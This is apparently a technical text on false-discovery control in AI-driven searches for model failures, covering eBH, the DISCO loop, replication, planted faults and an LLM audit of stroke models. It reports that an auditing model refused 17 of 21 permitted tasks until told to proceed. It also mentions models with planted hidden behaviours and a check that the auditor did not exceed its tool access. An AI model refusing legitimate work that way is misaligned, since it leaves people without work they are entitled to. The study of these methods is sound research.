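The most extensive measurements of eBH in a language-model loop come from Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who studied models that generate text and images. In the text tasks, a language model searched for dishes whose recipes another model writes at greater length in French than in English, or for topics on which that other model answers without hedging. In the image tasks, it searched for conditions that change the coat colour of generated cats or which hand generated people use, and for patterns that a model can or can't complete by mirror reflection.

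The mirror task is the closest to testing a classifier. The model receives half of a pattern and must draw the other half, and a program checks the result. Each hypothesis claims that the model's accuracy is above or below 90% under some condition.

The team first tried five searches that report patterns without any statistical test. These are the estimated FDRs:

| Search method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
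|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to describe its own behaviour | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Spread queries evenly over fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ask repeatedly within fewer categories | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Write edge cases, guided by earlier answers | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Keep a research log over several rounds | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Madras and colleagues summarise the range as about 0.4 to 0.95. Weighting their seven combinations of task and models equally gives 0.38 for the research log and 0.82 for self-description. Methods that adapted to earlier answers did better, but none was reliable across tasks. The edge-case method had an FDR of 0.08 when Claude searched for long French recipes and 0.83 when Gemini did. In the mirror task, the research-log method produced the claim that an image model's accuracy falls below 90% on half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model got 95 out of 100 new examples right.

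The team then used half of each search's query budget for testing. They tested each reported pattern on its own new queries and used eBH at level 0.1 to decide which patterns to keep. This lowered the average FDR to 0.02 or less on text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on image tasks. The rates above 0.1 may come from vaguely worded hypotheses that meant something different in the test and in the replication. The number of true findings fell by 36% on average.

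Some of that loss comes from the search itself, which had only half as many queries. BH would probably have lost less than eBH. Its guarantee would have applied because the list was complete before testing began and each pattern had separate queries, which made the p-values independent given the list. Madras and colleagues didn't report a comparison with BH.

### How replication estimated the FDR

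Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the team estimated how many findings were false by trying to reproduce them. For each reported pattern, a new agent was given the wording but no earlier results and told to try to disprove it. The agent collected 100 new answers and calculated a p-value.

The simplest estimate counts a finding as false if this p-value is above 0.05, which misclassifies weak but real effects. If a behaviour occurs 15% of the time and the baseline is 10%, a replication with 100 queries reaches significance in a little over 40% of cases.

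The FDRs above use Storey's estimate instead. When there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly, so half of them should be above 0.5. Real effects, even weak ones, rarely produce such large p-values. Doubling the number of findings with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false ones. If 6 of 40 findings have p-values above 0.5, about 12 of the 40 are probably false. The method overestimates the number of false findings when some have the direction of the effect wrong, because their p-values are nearly always above 0.5 and each is counted twice. The two estimates mostly agree on average. For the five uncorrected searches, the simple count gives 0.38 to 0.84 on text tasks and 0.49 to 0.62 on image tasks.

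Because the replication used the same models as the search, any systematic bias in how they judge the answers would be reproduced too.

### DISCO: counting only the hypotheses tested

Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, avoids correcting for tests that never happen. Using the number of hypotheses actually tested would break eBH's guarantee, because that number can depend on the e-values. Suppose a loop tests hypotheses one by one, none of which has a real effect, and stops as soon as the latest e-value is at least ten times the number tested so far. At q = 0.1, eBH with that number would accept the latest hypothesis. In the worst case, this happens with probability 0.1 at the first test, 0.05 at the second, 0.033 at the third, and so on. Over 30 independent tests, the probability of a false finding reaches about 33%.

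DISCO prevents this by limiting what the loop can learn from its results. Each round has these steps:

1. **Choose a hypothesis.** A language model either returns to an earlier hypothesis or writes a new one. It sees the wording of all earlier hypotheses, how often the loop has tested each, and a coarse status: weak evidence (a product below 0.99), moderate (0.99 to 50) or strong (50 or more). It never sees the target model's answers, and its memory is cleared before every round.
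2. **Fix the test.** The first time a hypothesis comes up, an agent commits to the statistical test, the baseline and the direction of the effect. Later rounds reuse this plan.
3. **Collect fresh data.** A separate model call writes 20 to 50 new queries from the wording of the hypothesis. It receives a list of the earlier queries so that it can avoid them, but no answers.
4. **Update the product.** The system runs the test on the new answers alone, converts the p-value and multiplies it into that hypothesis's product.
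5. **Freeze.** If the product reaches 50, or the hypothesis has been through three rounds, the loop can't test it again. The experiments also dropped hypotheses whose product fell below 0.99.

When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH to all the products, with K equal to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

### The two-part bound

DISCO's guarantee treats two situations separately. In the first, no hypothesis without a real effect ever reaches the freezing point of 50. If the status shows only that a product is still below 50, the rest of the loop can't react to whether it is 0.3 or 40. The exact value therefore has no influence on how many other hypotheses the loop tests, and the proof of eBH works again. In the second situation, a hypothesis with no effect does reach 50. The proof then assumes the worst, that every finding is false, and limits how often this can happen.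 Together,

FDR ≤ α × A + M × H.

H is the probability that a hypothesis with no effect reaches the freezing point. Among the no-effect hypotheses that stay below it, the average final product depends on the number of rounds, and A is the largest such average. M is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. The developer can calculate A and H by simulating many products with random p-values.

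With k = 0.2, α = 0.05, at most three rounds per hypothesis and at most 30 hypotheses, A is 0.75 and H is 0.0026. The bound is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 0.12, more than twice the intended 0.05. A refinement that accounts for the limited query budget lowers it to 0.068. Freezing at 200 and using k = 0.5 makes H so small that the bound is 0.052. Showing the loop more detail raises the bound, because a hypothesis with no effect has a much higher average product when it is known to be in the upper part of the range. In one setting with an extra status level, A was 5.3 and the bound rose to 0.28.

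M, the maximum number of hypotheses, still appears in this formula, so increasing it weakens the bound somewhat, but it is multiplied by a very small probability. The experiments used a second version of the bound, calculated after each run from the number of hypotheses tested and their statuses. Under this version, the probability that no hypothesis without an effect reached 50 was about 97% on average, and in that case the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%. Together, these limit the overall FDR to roughly 13%.

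### What DISCO gained

These are the average numbers of findings per run that passed replication at the 0.05 level, along with Storey's estimate of the FDR:

| Method | True findings, text | True findings, image | FDR, text | FDR, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research log, no correction | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Research log, then eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Loop like DISCO's, eBH with reserved room | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
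| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Similar loop, reports any product of 10 or more | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DISCO made over 60% more true findings than the loop with reserved room and more than twice as many as the corrected research log. These figures average two versions of DISCO. The coarse version hides the details of the results from the language model. The detailed version shows it exact products and summaries of the answers, but the resulting bound can become useless if one product ends just below 50. Hiding the details did little harm. The coarse version found 8.9 true patterns on text tasks, compared with 5.3 for the detailed version, and the two were about equal on image tasks.

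The rule in the last row, which reports every hypothesis whose product reaches 10, did about as well as DISCO even though it limits only the false-positive rate of each test, not the FDR. This is probably because most of the hypotheses that these loops tested were true, which left few chances for false findings. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded the FDR limit, while DISCO and the loop with reserved room stayed below it. A developer who doesn't know how good the proposer is can't assume that most of its hypotheses will be true.

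DISCO also had no clear advantage on the mirror task, the one most like a search for classifier failures. It averaged 1.05 true findings per run, against 1.00 for the loop with reserved room and 1.25 for the research log followed by eBH. With batches of 50, the budget allowed only eight rounds, and Madras and colleagues suggest that language models have poorer intuitions about such an unusual task. DISCO did find that the image model often fails to complete delicate, many-branched snowflakes, a pattern that replicated very clearly.

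### Which assumptions hold for a classifier

DISCO assumes that the target's answer to a query doesn't depend on earlier queries. A fixed classifier meets this condition. Most classifiers also give the same photograph the same label every time, whereas a generative model's answer can vary. All the randomness in testing such a classifier comes from the choice of photographs, so fresh data has to mean new photographs, drawn at random from the slice and the comparison group. If the developer retrains the classifier during the search, the products have to start again at 1.

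The second assumption is that the distribution of p-values is known when there is no effect. Small error counts allow only a few possible p-values, which aren't evenly spread, but randomizing the calculation corrects this. A null hypothesis such as "the lift is at most 5 points" is harder to handle. If the true lift is 2 points, the p-values will tend to be higher than evenly spread ones, by an unknown amount. Madras and colleagues give a bound that still holds in this case for eBH without its usual refinements. The bound is α plus M/(freezing point), where M is the number of hypotheses. With α = 0.1, 30 hypotheses and a freezing point of 50, it is 0.7, which is too high to be useful. A freezing point of 1,000 would lower it to 0.13, but few hypotheses would reach 1,000 in three rounds.

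Showing the proposer only coarse statuses such as "moderate evidence" rules out some of the most productive loops, including those where it reads the errors on closed umbrellas and suggests testing compact ones. A developer can keep this step by showing the proposer errors from a separate exploration set that has no connection to the photographs used in the tests. "Compact umbrellas" is then a new hypothesis, and its product of e-values starts at 1 because the evidence for the old wording doesn't carry over.

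With only one labelled test set, testing a hypothesis again on the same photographs breaks the rule that each e-value must be valid given the past. Testing a new hypothesis on them also breaks it if earlier results on those photographs influenced the choice of hypothesis, even through a coarse status. DISCO's use of the actual number of hypotheses also requires the data for different hypotheses to be independent, and a photograph that counts towards both "closed" and "indoors" violates this requirement. Madras and colleagues leave reusing data and revising hypotheses as open problems.

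Plain eBH is less restrictive. All the hypotheses can share the same photographs if the developer fixed the list before looking at the test set, and the FDR guarantee holds however much the slices overlap. For a loop that writes hypotheses as it goes, the developer can randomly divide the test set into batches beforehand and use each batch only once. A set of 5,000 umbrella photographs gives 25 batches of 200, which would be enough for eight hypotheses with three rounds each. If 30% of the umbrellas are closed, each batch contains about 60 closed ones.

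## Checking the whole loop and reporting its findings

A loop can use a proven formula at every step and still report too many false findings. Programs that identify proteins in a sample, for example, commonly use a method that provably controls the FDR under reasonable assumptions. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested such programs by adding hidden entries that would be wrong if reported, such as scrambled versions of real protein fragments, to the programs' reference databases and counting how many were reported. For one common type of data, none of the three programs kept to its stated FDR on every dataset.

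A developer can check a failure-testing loop by running it on cases with no fault to find and on cases with a planted fault. Drug-safety researchers check their methods in both ways. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* describes a test with 160 outcomes that the drugs shouldn't affect, plus artificial effects of three known sizes.

### Running the loop with nothing to find

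The developer shuffles the error marks within each class and runs the entire loop on the shuffled data. Repantis and colleagues could shuffle errors 50,000 times because their list of properties was fixed. A proposer that reads the errors has to write new hypotheses after every shuffle, so the developer may be able to run the loop only a few dozen times.

Every finding is then false, so the FDR is the share of runs that report a finding. If none of 30 runs reports one, the true share is below about 10% with 95% confidence. If many runs do, the likely causes are reused data, an invalid test or attempts missing from the log.

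Shuffling also removes any link between the membership judge's mistakes and the classifier's. If both make more mistakes on blurred photographs, the loop can pass this check and still report a false lift on the real errors.

A loop that retrieves or generates new images has no fixed set of errors to shuffle. The developer can instead replace the classifier with a stand-in that ignores the picture and gets, say, 8% of umbrella photographs wrong at random. Running the loop on a real classifier without the suspected fault is a more realistic test, but it's hard to be sure that the classifier has no faults. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a language model audit scientific results and datasets, some of them meant to be free of defects. Some apparent false alarms were real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

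Small effects cause a similar problem. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describe small neural networks trained on simulated patients. Some networks had a planted relationship and others had none. In 21 runs on networks without one, the model never reported an effect above the chosen threshold for the relationship planted in the others. But in each run it listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships, all of which were small but real irregularities in the networks. Whether these are false alarms depends on the minimum effect size, so the developer should set that minimum before the check.

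Runs on shuffled data can also show how much an agent's answer depends on the data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked a coding agent a yes/no question about each of 11 datasets. The agent answered each question 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). For five datasets it clearly answered "yes" only with the real data, and for another five it leaned towards "no". For the last dataset it leaned towards "yes", averaging 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to support a "yes".

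### Planting faults of known size

A loop that never reports anything would pass the shuffled-error check, so the developer also has to measure what the loop can find. The most precise way is to add a fault to the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier misses 8% of umbrellas, open or closed. A small program changes the classifier's answer for a random 13% of the closed umbrellas it gets right. The classifier now misses 20% of closed umbrellas, a lift of 12 points.

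Training a fault into the classifier is more realistic but less predictable. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes chest X-ray classifiers trained with a misleading correlation, too few examples of one group, or wrong labels for 30% of the positive images in one group. None of these settings fixes the size of the lift. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, mislabelled training photographs of groups such as "elephants with people". The classifier learned all the intended weaknesses in only 65 of 90 set-ups. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar problem: of 13 language models that supposedly had hidden behaviours, only seven passed a predefined check that the behaviour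 was present. A developer should therefore measure each planted fault before counting it as missed.

Planted faults can expose a proposer that never suggests the right condition, a judge that doesn't separate the groups clearly, or samples that are too small. But a detection rate applies only to similar faults and data. PlaneSpot found 88% of the weaknesses that Plumb and colleagues planted in classifiers of simple drawings, but only 48% of those planted in classifiers of photographs, even with more lenient criteria. They note that planted weaknesses may differ from natural ones.

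This check also does not measure false findings. A classifier trained on real photographs probably has weaknesses besides the planted ones, so a finding that nobody planted may still be true. A report therefore needs to give a false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate. In Dong's study of scientific code, asking the auditor about one step instead of the whole problem reduced the share of correct programs it flagged from 68.7% to 36.0%, but it also reduced the share of defective programs it caught from 87.7% to 72.8%.

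The developer should count refusals separately from misses. With a one-sentence instruction, the model in Liu and Yang's study declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually because the request left something undefined. After they added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24.

### Repeating findings on another source

The last check is to retest each confirmed finding on examples from another source, in case the failure occurs only in the first. Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may also hold only for one way of writing the prompts.

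Comparing the size of the lift in the two tests is better than counting passes. Even if ten findings are all real and each repeat test has 80% power, two will fail on average. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for clinical risk models and warns that estimates for small groups are unstable.

Replication can't reveal weaknesses that the loop missed. It can also reproduce a judge's bias, so the repeat test should use a different judge, preferably a person.

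### A blinded audit of stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) combined clean models, planted flaws and a test on later patients. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later. Each model used 25 facts recorded when the patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, each predicted two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

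This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each by changing the predicted log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*:

- One copy subtracted 1 for a particular group, such as women with a certain type of stroke. This lowers a risk of 50% to 27%.
- Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
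- The third added or subtracted 1 above an arbitrary cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could run code and request predictions for made-up patients, but it couldn't see inside the model. Liu and Yang later checked its tool use and found no attempt to do so. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of these three types in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the answers before the first run. For example, to get credit for finding a planted group, GPT-6 Astra had to describe a group whose overlap with it was at least 0.5 and report a drop of at least 0.5 in log-odds.

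The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so they count as 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. Liu and Yang also wrote a script specifically for these three types of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. The script found all 24 flaws, but the language model had to plan its own search.

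### Ten problems for every planted flaw

The language model listed an average of 10.0 problems per run on flawed models and 17.3 on clean ones. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But the first problem listed for a clean model was often wrong, so a problem's position on the list isn't enough to make it credible.

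Liu and Yang had also set a rule for checking every reported problem against the model's predictions. Groups and steps had to show an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a known risk factor reported as having a reversed effect had to lower the predicted risk on average. They expected no more than 10% of the reports to fail. Of the 1,089 that could be checked, 655 (60%) failed.

After seeing this, they sorted the failures into three classes:

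| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but smaller | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed effect | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Unusual group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

"Real but smaller" means that the average effect was at least half as large as reported, but below 0.25. Most of these effects were small steps, and two of the four kinds of model make their predictions in steps. Only 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find. Some of these reports may still be true for the particular patient the language model had made up.

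Liu and Yang chose the classes and their thresholds after seeing the results, so the 15% is weaker evidence than the 60%. A new audit could fix the same classes and thresholds in advance. The small steps are another reason for a developer to set a minimum lift.

The overall 15% also combines very different rates for the different types. Liu and Yang couldn't find 9% of the reported steps, 33% of the unusual groups or 55% of the reversed effects. At least 21 of the 22 reversed effects that passed were planted flaws, as were at least 24 of the 34 groups. Without these, at most one of 92 reports of a reversed effect passed, and at most 10 of 31 reports of an unusual group. Groups are the closest match to failure hypotheses, so the 96% detection rate is a poor guide to whether an additional finding is true.

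Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected relationships in the clean models held for the later patients. Most did not, so a relationship can be a real feature of a model without being true of patients. Of the 601 relationships that the language model listed, 68 held (11%), compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Of the 101 found by a scripted regression scan, 28 held (28%), but that list was shorter and contained only the scan's strongest candidates. Among relationships that also passed a test on the training data, the two lists had similar rates, at 33% and 30%.

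The planted flaws were large, and the prompt named their types, so the audit doesn't show how well the model would find an unexpected kind of flaw. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that methods for explaining image classifiers could reveal reliance on a misleading signal only when people knew which signal to look for. The search also used no patient outcomes, so it found odd predictions rather than higher error rates. A failure-testing loop needs correct labels to measure error rates.

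### A record that readers can check

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recommend recording which population each piece of evidence came from, whether its collection was complete, and what the auditors excluded and why. They also want reports to give a false-alarm rate alongside the limits of what the audit can detect. A record for an invented audit of the umbrella classifier might begin like this:

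| Whole audit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 84 proposed, 17 merged, 7 dropped as untestable before any results, 60 tested |
| What the proposer had seen | Task description and captions of 1,000 exploration photographs, marked right or wrong |
| Correction | Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% over all 60 |
| Runs on shuffled errors | 3 of 40 reported a finding |
| Planted lifts of 12 points | 12 of 20 found |

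Two hypotheses passed:

| Finding | Closed umbrellas | Umbrellas in falling snow |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Random sample of customers' photographs | One image generator |
| Examples removed | 14 half-open umbrellas | Not recorded |
| Membership judge | Two people, who agreed on 392 of 400 | A model, right on 95 of 100 images the classifier got right and 35 of 50 it got wrong |
| Comparison group | Open umbrellas, same source | Same prompt without snow |
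| Failures | 40 of 200, against 16 of 200 | 90 of 500, against 45 of 500 |
| Lift (95% interval) | 12 points (5 to 19) | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| One-sided p-value | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| Smallest lift found with 80% power | 13 points | 8 points |
| Replication | 150 photographs per group from another shop: 10 points (2 to 18) | 60 real photographs per group: 2 points (−9 to 13) |

The smallest lifts assume the strictest Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off, which applies when only one hypothesis passes.

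A reader can accept the finding about closed umbrellas because the photographs resemble those the classifier will handle, people judged them reliably, and the lift was similar at another shop. The replication's 10 points are probably the better estimate of the lift, because nobody selected that result for being large. The record doesn't show that the folded canopy causes the errors.

The snow finding has the smaller p-value but deserves more doubt. The judge was wrong on 30% of the misclassified images it was checked on. At that rate, about 40 of the 135 misclassified images could be in the wrong group, and moving 26 from the snow group to the other would remove the lift. Nobody recorded how many images were removed from each group, and the result may also depend on the generator.

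The replication doesn't refute the snow finding, because its interval includes a 9-point difference. Telling failure rates of 18% and 9% apart takes about 220 real photographs per group, according to the earlier sample-size formula. Until someone collects them, the developer should list snow as an unconfirmed lead. The 58 hypotheses that didn't pass are also undecided, because the loop missed 8 of the 20 planted faults.
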